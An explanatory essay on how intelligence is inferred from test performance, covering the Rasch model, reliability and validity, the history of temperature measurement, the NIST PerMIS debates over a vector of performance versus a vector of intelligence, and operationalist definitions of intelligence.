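# Inferring Intelligence from Measured Performance

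## Performance, capacity and the step between them

People ascribe intelligence to humans, animals and machines because of what they do, and no instrument measures it directly. Psychologists record answers to test questions and engineers record how many tasks a program completes, and both then infer something about the person or program from the results. The computer scientist Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, contrasts intelligence with mass and electric charge, which have precise definitions. When Sternberg and Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence in 1986, they got two dozen different answers, as the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai recount in *Defining intelligence* (2024).

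Anyone who tests a person or a machine therefore has to decide whether to report the results or the property they seem to indicate. A single student's exam marks can show what is involved in inferring the property from the results.

Suppose Nadia sits four exams and scores 82 in algebra, 78 in geometry, 55 in history and 61 in French. These marks record her performance, which is what observers see a system do on given tasks under given conditions (here, those papers, on those mornings, without a calculator). A capacity is a lasting property of a system that helps to explain its performance on many tasks and that nobody observes directly. If Nadia did well in algebra and geometry because she reasons well about quantities, that reasoning is a capacity. She still has it when she is asleep, and it should help her on a paper she has never seen. An ability is a particular named capacity, such as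 reasoning or memory.

Like anxiety and self-esteem, intelligence is a construct, meaning a property that researchers use a theory to infer from observations. Constructs can't be observed directly, but that is no reason to reject them. Gignac and Szodorai point out that other sciences also depend on constructs, such as energy in physics, the chemical bond in chemistry, and an organism's fitness in biology.

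When researchers build a statistical model, the unobserved quantity in it that stands for a construct is a latent variable. One of the simplest examples is the Rasch model of 1960, which gives the chance that a test taker answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, the latent variable, and β is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. When ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, it is about 73%. Nobody observes θ, so the analyst looks for the values of θ and β that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. Nadia's 82 in algebra is her actual score on one paper, but her θ is an estimate that would change if the analyst chose a different model. Models that derive the chance of success from ability and difficulty in this way are called item response models.

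### Scoring and measuring

Testing a machine looks much like testing a student. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and can use this learning to answer questions or write computer code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. For example, HumanEval consists of programming problems, and MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects.

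In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) imagine someone who gives 1,000 multiple-choice questions to 100 language models and ranks the models by the share they get right. The tester has scored the models, but measuring them also requires that the numbers correspond to some underlying property in a principled way. To go from "this model answered 47 of 60 questions correctly" to "this model has an ability of 2.3", the tester needs what Truong and Koyejo call a warrant, a justified belief that the test measures the ability and that the scoring accurately converts answers into estimates.

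Much of the evidence for such warrants comes from correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Computing one takes scores from many people, such as the algebra and geometry marks of Nadia's whole year rather than hers alone. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the two sets have in common. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of about 0.45 between people's overall intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity, so the two share only about a fifth of their variation.

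A correlation alone does not establish its cause. Algebra and geometry marks may rise together because one ability serves both subjects, because the same pupils had good teachers in both, or because practice in one subject directly helps with the other. Some psychologists represent the last possibility with network models, in which test items influence one another and there is no latent variable.

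### Reliable scores and valid ones

The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when testers repeat the procedure on a population, and adds that no single examinee is completely consistent. Some of the inconsistency is sampling luck, and we can estimate its size. If two language models score 86% and 84%, each on its own random draw of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the two-point gap is barely larger than the standard error.

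A score is valid if it means what people take it to mean, though theorists disagree about what that requires. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Suppose Nadia had to write her history paper in French. She might score 55 every time, but the mark would still reflect her French as well as her history. The US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* calls this construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from extraneous factors and distort what the scores mean. An extreme case is a language model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark, because its score repeats perfectly but reveals almost nothing about how well it reasons.

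### The comparison with temperature

Physical instruments depend on inference too. A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column, and its user infers a temperature. The physicist Norman Campbell called temperature a "derived" magnitude for this reason, in contrast to length, which one can measure by laying rods end to end. Even measuring length takes some inference, because a rod expands as it warms and a careful user corrects for that with an equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, which gives these examples, distinguishes an instrument's reading from the outcome of a measurement. A reading is only a state of the instrument, such as the marks on a completed questionnaire. An outcome is a claim about the thing being measured, with a unit and an uncertainty, such as a mass of 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. How direct a measurement is is therefore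 a matter of degree, and depends on how much theory one needs to get from the reading to the outcome and how well people have tested that theory.

The testing took centuries in the case of temperature. Liquids expand at different rates as they warm, and the rates are not proportional to one another, so two thermometers with different liquids can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. No one can tell which liquid expands evenly without already knowing the temperature. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argues that scientists escaped this circularity by repeated correction. They started from sensations of hot and cold and built thermoscopes, which show which of two things is hotter without giving a number. Thermometers followed, and their steadier readings allowed sharper tests of theory, which led to better thermometers.

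Agreement between methods counted for a good deal in deciding which to trust. Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of furnaces from the shrinkage of clay pieces, and critics preferred other methods. Chang, quoted in lecture notes from NYU, judged that each rival standard was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main advantage was that they agreed with one another.

In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, the philosopher Larroulet Philippi attributes the credibility of thermometers to three achievements: scientists tied temperature to other quantities, gained confidence that their instruments were shielded from disturbances such as changes in air pressure, and made predictions that came out approximately right. For intelligence tests to be as credible, they would need a quantitative theory of how a person's capacity and a question's difficulty combine to produce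 an answer. Testers would have to exclude or correct for fatigue, coaching and language. Tests that work on different principles would have to yield the same value, and that value would have to predict results that nobody has yet collected.

Larroulet Philippi thinks earthquakes are a closer model than heat. In 1935 Charles Richter defined an earthquake's magnitude by the largest swing it produces on a particular kind of seismometer, corrected for distance. The definition would have failed if stations in different places had assigned the same earthquake different magnitudes, or if the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes had varied with distance. Lexile, a programme for measuring reading ability, allows similar checks. Easy and hard questions should give the same estimate of a student's ability, and the ratio between any two students' odds of answering correctly should be the same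 at every level of difficulty. The Rasch model implies this constant ratio because the odds of success are e^(θ − β), so the difficulty, β, cancels out when one student's odds are divided by another's. A student who is one unit ahead of another should have about 2.7 times the odds on every question.

High scorers on intelligence tests are more likely to earn advanced degrees and to enter fields such as science, and for Gamez this link with outside achievement is what makes the tests plausible. But the tests still lack the quantitative theory they would need. Larroulet Philippi, who defends the possibility of measuring human attributes, grants that no detailed theory of this kind exists for most such attributes.

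The psychologist Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, is more pessimistic. He draws on Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale but wrote that it "properly speaking does not permit the measure of the intelligence" and only arranges diverse intelligences in a hierarchy. On Michell's reading, the steps between levels may differ in kind, because harder questions call on different capacities and not simply on more of the same one. One can rank people on such an attribute, but not measure it. Larroulet Philippi replies that many psychometricians, the specialists in psychological testing, use "ability" to mean the postulated cause of the answers, not the bundle of skills that a test samples, so variety among the skills does not settle whether the ability can be measured. The reply seems right, but it only leaves open the possibility that intelligence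 is measurable. For now, intelligence tests are more like thermoscopes, which order temperatures without measuring them, than thermometers. An IQ score gives a person's place in a population whose average is set at 100, and the step from 90 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 130 to 140.

Tests of machines have had much less time to mature. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a field that often relies on ad hoc metrics without a coherent theory behind them. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note that people "invented" temperature as a construct and agreed on reference points for it, and they see no objection in principle to doing the same for cognitive capabilities.

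### Two ways the inference fails

A capacity may fail to show in performance. Nadia may have had a fever on the morning of the history exam, or may not have cared about the mark. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as a maximal capacity partly because people do not always use their full capacity. Gamez describes two agents who both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres for a reward, though only one is strong enough to do it. If intelligence is measured by rewards, the strong agent scores higher even though both plans were equally good. A language model may perform poorly because an instruction is badly worded or because it lacks a tool. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, training or incentives to bring out the best performance a system can give. A low score after careful elicitation is better evidence of a missing capacity than a low score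 on one careless attempt, but a better prompt may always exist.

Performance may also come from something other than the capacity. Nadia may have seen the algebra paper the night before. The same problem can arise without cheating. A typical adult can repeat back about seven digits, but in a well-documented case from memory research, two college students practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82. One of them got to 106 after another 350 hours. These figures would be absurd as measures of general memory, because such training hardly transfers. In a separate study, Norris and colleagues found that people who trained on digits got no better at remembering letters. Gignac and Szodorai see the same problem in AI, where developers often train systems on material that the tests contain. A high score then shows what they call achievement, but doesn't show how the system would handle a novel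 problem.

When a decision depends on the score, such as whether to offer someone a place on a course, the NCME glossary calls a wrongful rejection a false negative and a wrongful acceptance a false positive. Guarding against one does little to prevent the other. Better testing conditions can reveal a hidden capacity, but they will not expose a memorised answer. To do that, the tester has to change the questions while keeping the demand on the capacity the same.

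### Lists, averages and what to report

Here, a vector is an ordered list of numbers in which each position has a fixed meaning. Nadia's marks form the vector (82, 78, 55, 61) and her classmate Tom's form (55, 61, 82, 78), so both have an average of 69. Someone choosing between them for a mathematics course would prefer Nadia, but could not tell this from their averages. Once the marks are averaged, nobody can recover the list from the result.

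Truong and Koyejo make the same point about language models. One model may be strong in reasoning and weak in factual recall, another the reverse, and their mean scores can be identical. If the Rasch model holds, however, knowing which questions the taker got right adds no information about ability beyond the number of correct answers. Truong and Koyejo therefore advise testing whether the Rasch model fits before trusting a total score.

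Lists, however, often give no ranking. If one system is ahead on every item, it ranks higher under any weighting. Otherwise, someone has to choose the weights, and the choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many sides for a single scale and need several measures that vary with the purpose. Intelligence may well be another such concept.

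In 2000, workshops at NIST, the US standards institute, posed a choice between two kinds of list. A vector of performance (VP) lists a system's measured results on the tasks or outputs named in its specification. A vector of intelligence (VI) lists inferred values for the capacities or internal properties that supposedly produce performance.

AI evaluations report both performance and capacity. A benchmark score records what a system did, while two prominent measures of progress estimate an ability using methods from item response theory. The time horizon of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is not tied to an outside quantity such as human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that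 this lets the index merge many benchmarks but makes the resulting number harder to interpret. Romero and colleagues instead propose a profile of 18 capability and knowledge scales. On each scale, a level stands for the share of the world's population that would succeed, so if each step cuts the share by a factor of ten, level 2 means one person in a hundred. Because no one has tested the whole world's population, they use a language model to extrapolate from existing samples.

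A record of results is hard to dispute, but it holds only for the tasks tested and the conditions of the test. People deciding whether to use a system usually have other tasks in mind. An estimate of capacity covers those tasks too, but it is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Anyone who publishes such an estimate would do well to include the result for each question, so that others can fit a different model to the same answers.

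## The NIST proposals: a vector of performance and a vector of intelligence

In August 2000, engineers, computer scientists and a few brain researchers met for three days at NIST in Gaithersburg, Maryland. They wanted to work out how to compare machines that their builders called intelligent, such as unmanned army vehicles, search-and-rescue robots and factory controllers. The meeting was the first in the Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) series. NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop* (2010) lists three aims: to measure performance, to evaluate intelligence, and to relate the two.

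The motive was largely practical. Evans and Messina (2000) wrote in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems* that agencies funding research could not tell whether the results met their requirements, and that buyers had no impartial reviews like those in *Consumer Reports*. Research teams often built every part of a robot from scratch, even parts that other laboratories had already built well.

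Alex Meystel, who chaired the programme, drafted a white paper to prepare the discussion, and more than twenty colleagues edited it or added to it. *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy* (Meystel and colleagues, 2000) set out the vector of performance (VP) and the vector of intelligence (VI). The workshop's advisory board argued over the draft by e-mail for several months. Meystel and Messina (2001) included the letters, under the title *The Preliminary Discussions*, in the proceedings they edited, *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems*.

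### Intelligence as success

The white paper uses the definition of intelligence that James Albus, an engineer at NIST, gave in 1991: "an ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". An action is appropriate if it increases the probability of success, and success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. For a robot delivering a parcel to an upstairs office, finding the lift is a subgoal. If the lift is broken, looking for a ramp is more appropriate than pressing the button again because it raises the chance of delivery.

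This definition ties intelligence to results without equating them. It is framed in terms of probability, so a single success proves little. H.-H. Bothe, a contributor to the white paper, noted that success depends on chance as well as on the system's faculties. The definition also ties the measure to a goal. L. Fogel, another contributor, concluded that no absolute metric could exist, because the same accomplishment may be worth a great deal to one person and little to another.

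Some board members thought the definition was too broad. Dimitar Filev of Ford observed in the letters that every robust control algorithm fits the first part of it, since engineers build such algorithms to cope with uncertainty. Filev therefore wanted to consider also whether a system creates and updates its own subgoals, which very few controllers did. John Laird thought the definition was too narrow, because chess requires intelligence but involves no uncertainty. Laird preferred a definition from the AI pioneer Allen Newell, in which intelligence is the ability to use the knowledge one has to choose actions that serve one's goals. Under that definition, a system that lacks the relevant knowledge is ignorant, and one that has it but fails to use it is stupid. The two are hard to tell apart from results alone, because both fail the same task.

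### The vector of performance

VP starts from a specification. Suppose a hotel orders a controller that must keep its rooms between 20 and 22 °C and between 40% and 50% humidity, and use no more than 30 kilowatt-hours a day. Meystel and colleagues call the list of required outputs the target vector. Each output is one axis of a "performance space". Since the hotel accepts a range on all three axes, the target is a box in that space rather than a point.

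Engineers then test a real controller and obtain its measured vector, say 21.5 °C, 52% and 28 kilowatt-hours. Finally, they compare this vector with the zone. The result is a degree of membership, which is the extent to which the measured vector belongs to the class of acceptable vectors, so it has no unit. Partial membership comes from fuzzy set theory, whose founder, Lotfi Zadeh, gave the workshop's banquet speech.

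The white paper prescribes no formula for membership. A simple one would give a value of 1 to any output inside its range and reduce the value steadily to 0 at some distance outside. If the value for humidity reaches 0 at ten points out of range, the controller above scores 0.8 for humidity and 1 for the other two outputs. The usual rule in fuzzy logic combines the three scores by taking the smallest, which gives 0.8, whereas averaging them gives 0.93. A rival controller that misses every requirement slightly and scores 0.85 three times would therefore score higher than the first controller under the usual rule but lower under the average. The workshop addressed this choice. Its programme, NIST's *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2000), includes a talk by L. Polyakov called "In Defense of the Additive Form for Evaluating Vectors".

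Whole machines are harder to evaluate than their individual parts. A robot's vision, planning and steering each have their own specification, and control engineers know how to compare each part with its target. Meystel and colleagues admitted that they had not yet thought much about how to combine these comparisons into one for the whole robot, but they were optimistic that someone would find a way.

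### The climate system and the obtuse device

The white paper's main example is an "Artificial Climate System", which resembles the hotel controller but has a vaguer goal. It must keep the temperature Θ and the humidity h within tolerances ΔΘ and Δh at each time t, and it must also satisfy

F(Θ, ΔΘ, h, Δh, t) ≤ ΔF

where F is a function that reflects what people find comfortable and ΔF is the limit on it. If experimenters have already determined F, this is an ordinary if difficult control problem. If nobody knows F, the system has to learn it from the people in the room. It records when they switch the ventilator, the cooler or the humidifier on and off, and what the temperature and humidity were at those moments. It may find that one guest wants cool air at night and another does not, or that their choices vary with the weather outside.

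Meystel and colleagues then make the task harder in stages. The system should reduce how often people have to adjust it. If several people with different tastes share the building, minimising total adjustments amounts to finding a consensus among them. A hotel owner may also want to minimise energy use while keeping complaints below a set level. They argue that each stage requires more learning, reasoning and generalisation, and that one can judge the system's intelligence by the breadth and depth of the goals it achieves.

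But adjustments, complaints and energy are outputs that the hotel could measure and add to VP. The example shows that a richer goal requires more of the system, but an observer would still judge the system by its performance on a longer list of outputs, so the example gives no reason to measure anything besides performance.

Meystel and colleagues also describe a case in which greater intelligence can lower measured performance. They imagine an "obtuse" device that only holds the temperature within a fixed interval, and does so excellently. A more intelligent device in the same room starts to alter the humidity and look for correlations in the operator's recent commands, none of which the user needs, and it may hold the temperature less well. The obtuse device scores higher on a VP that contains only temperature. They compare the more intelligent device to an overeducated person in a simplistic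 job.

They explain this by distinguishing closed problems from open ones. A problem is closed if the user can list every requirement in measurable terms, and an intelligent system is then an unnecessary expense. In an open problem, parts of the task are unclear at the start, new variables appear while the system is running, and the system must learn many of its rules of action as it works. Nobody can write a full VP for an open problem in advance. This is the white paper's best argument for VI, because a buyer who cannot list the future tasks needs some other evidence about how the machine will handle them.

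### The vector of intelligence

Meystel and colleagues list 25 coordinates that a VI might contain, lettered (a) to (y). The table explains six of them and applies each to the hotel.

| Coordinate | What it describes | In the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Temporal depth of memory | How far back the system's records go | Days of guests' adjustments that it keeps |
| (b) Number of stored objects | How many units of information it can handle | Rooms, guests and devices it can keep track of |
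| (e) Density of associative links | The average number of stored relationships per object | Links from a guest to times of day and preferred temperatures |
| (i) Planning horizon | How far ahead it plans at each level of detail | Minutes ahead for a fan, hours ahead for the building |
| (k) Response time | How long it takes to respond | Delay between a change in a room and the correction |
| (l) Spatial scope of attention | How large an area it considers at once | One room or a whole floor |

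A higher number is not always better. Too many associative links slow down problem solving, so the list also includes (h), the ability to choose the best depth of association. Other entries describe the problem rather than the machine, such as (r), the number of variables to take into account, and (u), the amount of text available to the problem solver. Response time can be measured from outside, so it would fit just as well in VP. Paul Davis, a board member, remarked in the letters that memory and processing speed can also sound like measures of performance. Sukhan Lee, another contributor, praised the list as comprehensive but doubted that anyone could form a measure of intelligence from it. Lee feared that the features might be expressions of intelligence rather than what produces it.

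Most of the coordinates concern the structure of the system, and Meystel and colleagues accepted that someone would have to connect them to success that a user can see. They compared this to building codes, which specify the thickness of structural members even though the purpose is to keep the building from collapsing. Such rules work because engineers can calculate the load a beam of a given thickness will carry. The white paper contains no comparable method for calculating the number of complaints from a planning horizon.

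With such a calculation, an engineer could use VI for design. The white paper states the problem in symbols:

[VP_T → VI] → min C

The engineer starts from the target performance VP_T, looks for the sets of internal properties that would achieve it, and picks the set with the lowest cost C. Suppose the hotel will accept at most one adjustment per guest per week. A controller with a week of memory costs $300 but requires three adjustments per guest per week. One with a month of memory costs $500 and requires one, and one with a year of memory costs $900 and also requires one. The engineer picks the month-memory controller because it is the cheapest that meets the hotel's limit. The year-memory controller has a higher value on coordinate (a) but doesn't reduce the number of adjustments any further.

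The example also shows why an engineer cannot infer VI from VP alone. Two controllers with different memories perform the same, so an engineer who sees only the one adjustment per week cannot tell which one is installed. Getting from VP to VI requires additional tests or inspecting the machine's internals. Meystel and colleagues ended their account of VI by asking whether anyone had ever done this for genuinely intelligent systems, and they did not answer.

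### What a difference in VI would mean

The white paper closes with a list of questions for the workshop. Three of them concern the relation between the vectors: whether to measure VI in addition to VP or instead of it, what a difference in VI implies when two systems have the same VP, and whether one can express that difference in dollars.

Board members disagreed even about whether there were two things to measure. Davis wanted VI in addition to VP because VI concerns internal capabilities and VP concerns observable tasks. Thomas Whalen thought the two came "to the same thing, just with a different emphasis". Walter Freeman, who studied the dynamics of animal brains, rejected the wording of the question: "we don't measure intelligence; we infer it from measurements of performance". Meystel replied that people infer everything they measure from measurements of other, related things. That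 is true even of temperature, but inferring temperature from a thermometer relies on a tested theory, and there was no such theory for VI.

Davis gave the most useful answer about systems with equal VP, which is that their results may match only because the testers set too few tasks to tell the systems apart. The month-memory and year-memory controllers tie in a test that runs for one spring, but the year-memory controller might do better when winter returns. On this view, a claim that two such systems differ in VI is a prediction about tasks nobody has set yet, and later results can show it to be wrong. Davis did not expect anyone to be able to infer VI from VP soon.

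Whalen pointed out that if VP leaves out cost, the more intelligent system will sometimes be more expensive and sometimes cheaper. If VP includes every cost, benefit and risk, nothing else about the system matters economically. Whalen's argument is sound for a buyer whose VP covers everything, but no VP can do that in an open problem. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the hotel will add a conference hall, and only the year-memory controller could run the hall without a $3,000 refit. The expected saving is $600, which is more than the $400 price difference between the year-memory and month-memory controllers. A buyer can therefore put a price on VI, provided someone knows how the internal difference will affect the new task and how likely that task is. Researchers can now use data to test whether internal properties or past results better predict performance on such new tasks.

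Freeman suggested a formula. For each class of benchmark n,

VI[n] = VP[n] / VC[n]

where VC is what the system cost to build, in time and money. Freeman intended the ratio to penalise anyone who builds "a machine gun to kill a fly", and proposed three classes of benchmark: recognising patterns, such as the odour of explosives among other smells; finding a way through natural terrain in search of fuel; and carrying out instructions in ordinary language. Meystel welcomed the idea of dividing by cost. But suppose a $50 thermostat has a membership of 0.9 in its target zone and a $500 learning controller has 0.95. The thermostat's ratio is 0.018 and the controller's is 0.0019, so the thermostat would count as more than nine times as intelligent. The formula measures value for money, which a buyer may well want to know, but it is not a measure of a capacity.

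Whalen also considered how we explain cases where the two vectors differ in a human being. We suspect poor motivation or a specific disability when someone's intelligence seems higher than their performance, and a faulty test or extraordinary motivation when it seems lower. Whalen took this as a reason to doubt that the distinction between VI and VP was sharp enough for calculation. But it seems to be a better reason for keeping them separate, since these explanations would make no sense if intelligence and performance were the same thing.

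### One measure for all applications, or a test for each

Meystel wanted a measure of intelligence that did not depend on the application, mainly so that engineers could reuse components. The discussion arose from a remark by John Cherniavsky of the US National Science Foundation, who liked limited tests such as the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), in which teams test their search software on shared collections of documents. Search software and autonomous vehicles both need parts that group information and recognise patterns. Meystel studied the TREC results and called them great work, but found that they showed only how well each package retrieved documents, not whether its pattern recogniser was worth putting in a vehicle. Without that information, Meystel wrote in *The Preliminary Discussions*, engineers had to reinvent the part.

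Meystel used factory controls as a precedent. About forty years earlier, engineers had designed separate electrical controls for every metal-cutting machine, until they realised that one kind of programmable controller could run them all. Meystel believed that intelligence also relied on a few common operations: combining items, searching, focusing attention, grouping, and ranking the results. A machine could repeat these operations at every level of detail, from single points in an image to whole objects and scenes. Each application would need only a translator to put its problems into a common language.

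Whalen objected that many people are superb at these operations in one field, such as music, and average or worse in another. A machine that was good at all five in one area would probably not be "plug and play" in the next. Davis cited psychological research in support of several distinct intelligences, a claim that depends on how one interprets the correlations among human test scores. Whether a component can be reused depends heavily on the translator, which Meystel regarded as a technicality. If most of the difficulty of a new field is in translating its problems, a high score on searching and grouping will be a poor predictor of the component's performance there.

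Cherniavsky doubted that a general measure was achievable and preferred to define intelligence relative to a domain, since some people are "car intelligent" but "literature ignorant". Evans and Messina likewise expected that no single test of intelligence would suffice, because so many disciplines and applications were involved. They also advised against spending much time on measures modelled on human intelligence, which were controversial even for humans.

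Limited tests also have weaknesses, and Evans and Messina raised two. A robot may cross a pile of rubble because of good tracks rather than good software, so a test of the whole machine can lead evaluators to credit the wrong part. Developers may also tailor a robot to a well-known test course, but results are hard to reproduce without a fixed course. One remedy they considered was to test components separately, for example by giving the path planner its own problems without the cameras and motors. That would help with Meystel's problem of reuse too, without requiring a general theory of intelligence.

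A. Yavnai, whose argument appears in the white paper, proposed measuring autonomy instead. Yavnai's reason was that designers and users want a machine that can operate on its own. Intelligence makes this possible but is not itself something they require. Yavnai also thought that people would agree more easily on a definition of autonomy than on one of intelligence. The climate system offers some support for this, because it is easy to count how often people have to intervene.

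Agreeing on a definition of autonomy was harder. In the white paper's glossary, L. Fogel defines autonomy as the ability to generate one's own purposes without outside instruction. The climate system would fail that definition because it takes its goals entirely from guests and owners. Whalen's entry calls a system autonomous if circumstances are likely to arise in which nobody can predict what it will do, and a learning controller might meet that definition. Three years later, *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Albus and Messina, 2003) reported on an attempt to define levels of autonomy. It described the issue as complex because the levels must account for the difficulty of the task and the environment as well as the human's part in the work. A robot that needs no help in an empty corridor, for example, may need constant help in a forest.

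### Deep constructs and the complaint about human tests

Larry Reeker of NIST made the most developed case for looking inside the machine. In *Theoretical Constructs and Measurement of Performance and Intelligence in Intelligent Systems*, Reeker (2001) distinguished surface measurement from measurement at deeper levels. Surface measurement records behaviour and lets engineers compare machines. Deep measurement concerns theoretical constructs, the quantities in a scientific theory of how the machine works, and Reeker argued that it makes the machine's behaviour predictable.

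Reeker had given examples in a letter to the board in July 2000. Testers of search software report recall, the share of the relevant documents the software finds, and precision, the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. Both are surface measures. An engineer can go further by switching on a thesaurus or a grammatical parser, or changing the weights given to words, and recording how recall and precision change on a particular collection of texts. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has more internal quantities: the states the program distinguishes, the function that assigns rewards, and the policy by which it chooses actions. Reeker hoped engineers could use these to predict how well such a program would do on a given kind of problem, then combine the predictions for all of a machine's parts into one for the whole machine.

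Deep constructs would supply a criterion that the 25 coordinates lacked, since a coordinate would be included only if it helped predict results. Reeker was describing work that had hardly begun. The criterion is hard to meet because it requires a theory for each kind of machine, and a quantity that predicts well in a search engine may have no counterpart in a robot. Researchers today face much the same difficulty when they try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal structure.

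In an appendix on human testing, Meystel and colleagues complained that all psychological tests of intelligence rely on successful performance of particular tasks and do not attempt a reasonably comprehensive model of intelligence. They found this understandable for human beings but "unforgivable" for machines such as vehicles and unmanned power plants. An engineer can read a machine's program and find out how much it stores, but a psychologist cannot look inside Nadia's head to see how she solved an algebra problem.

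The complaint is a little too sweeping. Psychologists did have item response models, although these don't specify what goes on in the test taker's mind. The same appendix describes "elementary cognitive tasks", which psychologists design around particular mental processes such as visual search or retrieval from long-term memory. The tasks are so easy that nearly everyone gets them right, often in less than a second, so testers compare response times and how much they vary between trials. These tasks provide a partial model of the processes involved, but not the comprehensive one the white paper called for.

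A year later, in *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems*, Messina, Meystel and Reeker (2001) made the point more carefully. They wrote that IQ remains controversial partly because its underlying model is incomplete, but that it still has some consistency and some power to predict what people will do. They wanted a measure for machines with the same properties, and hoped to do better because one can "get into the heads" of artifacts more readily than of humans.

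Their white paper reprints the 25 coordinates with small changes, still as "an example", and adds a list of 18 abilities that tests should cover, including interpreting vague commands, revising plans, coping with failed sensors and predicting events. In one illustration, an office robot has to collect signatures for a purchase. It must work out who needs to sign, find them, and decide whether to wait for someone who is away or ask another person with the same authority. If the vice president refuses to sign without more information, the robot must fetch it and return. A tester would judge all of this by watching the robot at work, and so would infer the 18 abilities from performance, whereas many of the 25 coordinates are properties that one might read from a design. The term "vector of intelligence" could refer to either.

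### Technology readiness and the missing measurements

In *Performance Measures for Intelligent Systems*, Albus and Meystel (2003) wrote that the earlier workshops had produced outlines of a theory of performance measures, and that the series would now begin to examine practical problems in commerce, industry and the military. They gave particular attention to technology readiness, NASA's nine-level scale for judging whether equipment is mature enough for use. At level 1 engineers have only reported basic principles, at level 6 they have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in real missions. The scale does not measure intelligence, since an ordinary thermostat would be at level 9.

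Madhavan and Messina, in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) 2006 Workshop*, describe how the US Army Research Laboratory used the scale in 2002 and 2003 to assess whether the navigation system of an unmanned ground vehicle had reached level 6. Experts chose waypoints from aerial maps of vegetated, arid and urban terrain, and the testers varied the starting point, direction and length of each mission at random. The vehicle ran 646 missions over about 560 kilometres. The testers recorded whether it completed each one, how far and how long it drove without help, and why any mission ended early. These measurements were effectively a VP. The sample was large enough to support statistical conclusions, and the randomised routes made it harder to tailor the vehicle to the test.

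The proceedings' listings show no comparable trial of VI. Several titles in the 2000 programme refer to measuring machine intelligence, including R. Finkelstein's "A Method for Evaluating the IQ of Intelligent Systems" and J. Hernández-Orallo's "On the Computational Measurement of Intelligence Factors", but none mentions measured values for the 25 coordinates. Most of the 2002 volume, NIST's *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* (2002), is about the performance of particular systems, such as assistive robots and road-detection software, though one paper is titled "Measuring Classifier Intelligence". The 2003 meeting still had sessions on machine intelligence, as well as one on technology readiness, according to NIST's *PerMIS ’03 Final Agenda* (2003).

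A paper may contain a measurement that its title does not mention, and some engineers surely recorded the memory or response time of their own machines. But a VI as the white paper describes it would need values for a whole set of coordinates from more than one system, and evidence that those values helped explain how well the systems performed. After the first workshop, Messina and colleagues still wrote that they did not know the basis for grading intelligence and were "not too active in fighting this ignorance".

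## Arguments about whether performance defines intelligence or only indicates it

On the NIST advisory board, Whalen thought that VP and VI were effectively the same, while Freeman thought that people infer intelligence from performance. Psychologists had been arguing about this since the 1920s. If intelligence is just doing well at certain tasks, a complete list of results fully describes it, but if it is a capacity that helps to produce those results, they are only evidence of it and can be misleading.

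### Defining intelligence by its tests

After the US Army tested its recruits in the First World War, psychologists announced that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that an intelligence test is not a measure like a foot rule, because people have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers, bricks or molecules, but not intelligence. A year later, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what the tests test", a definition psychologists still quote.

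Boring started from the facts that people's scores on an intelligence test differ greatly, that each person scores about the same on a second attempt, and that a different test ranks people in roughly the same order. Children also improve until adolescence but mostly keep their rank within a group. Boring thought these facts showed that there was a measurable capacity, and that one could at first define it only as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test.

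The definition lets people test intelligence without first settling what it really is, and anyone can check a claim about it by giving the test. It also makes alarming claims less worrying. A national mental age of fourteen, for example, means only that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age, while skill and knowledge go on growing. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman set out the general doctrine, operationalism, which holds that a concept means the same as the operations used to measure it.

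If test performance defines intelligence, as operationalists hold, then every new test defines a new intelligence. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Denny Borsboom considers a test of algebra, geometry and history. For an operationalist, algebra and geometry together define one attribute, and geometry and history together define another, so the whole test cannot measure a single thing. Adaptive testing also makes no sense on this view. A computer picks each question according to the student's previous answers, so the tester compares the abilities of students who may have answered different questions.

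Classical test theory, the older statistical theory of testing, defines a person's true score as their average score over endless repetitions of the same test, with their memory wiped each time. Borsboom points out that if intelligence is the true score on a test, then any test used this way is valid by definition. Even a quiz about football would be a valid test of whatever it measures.

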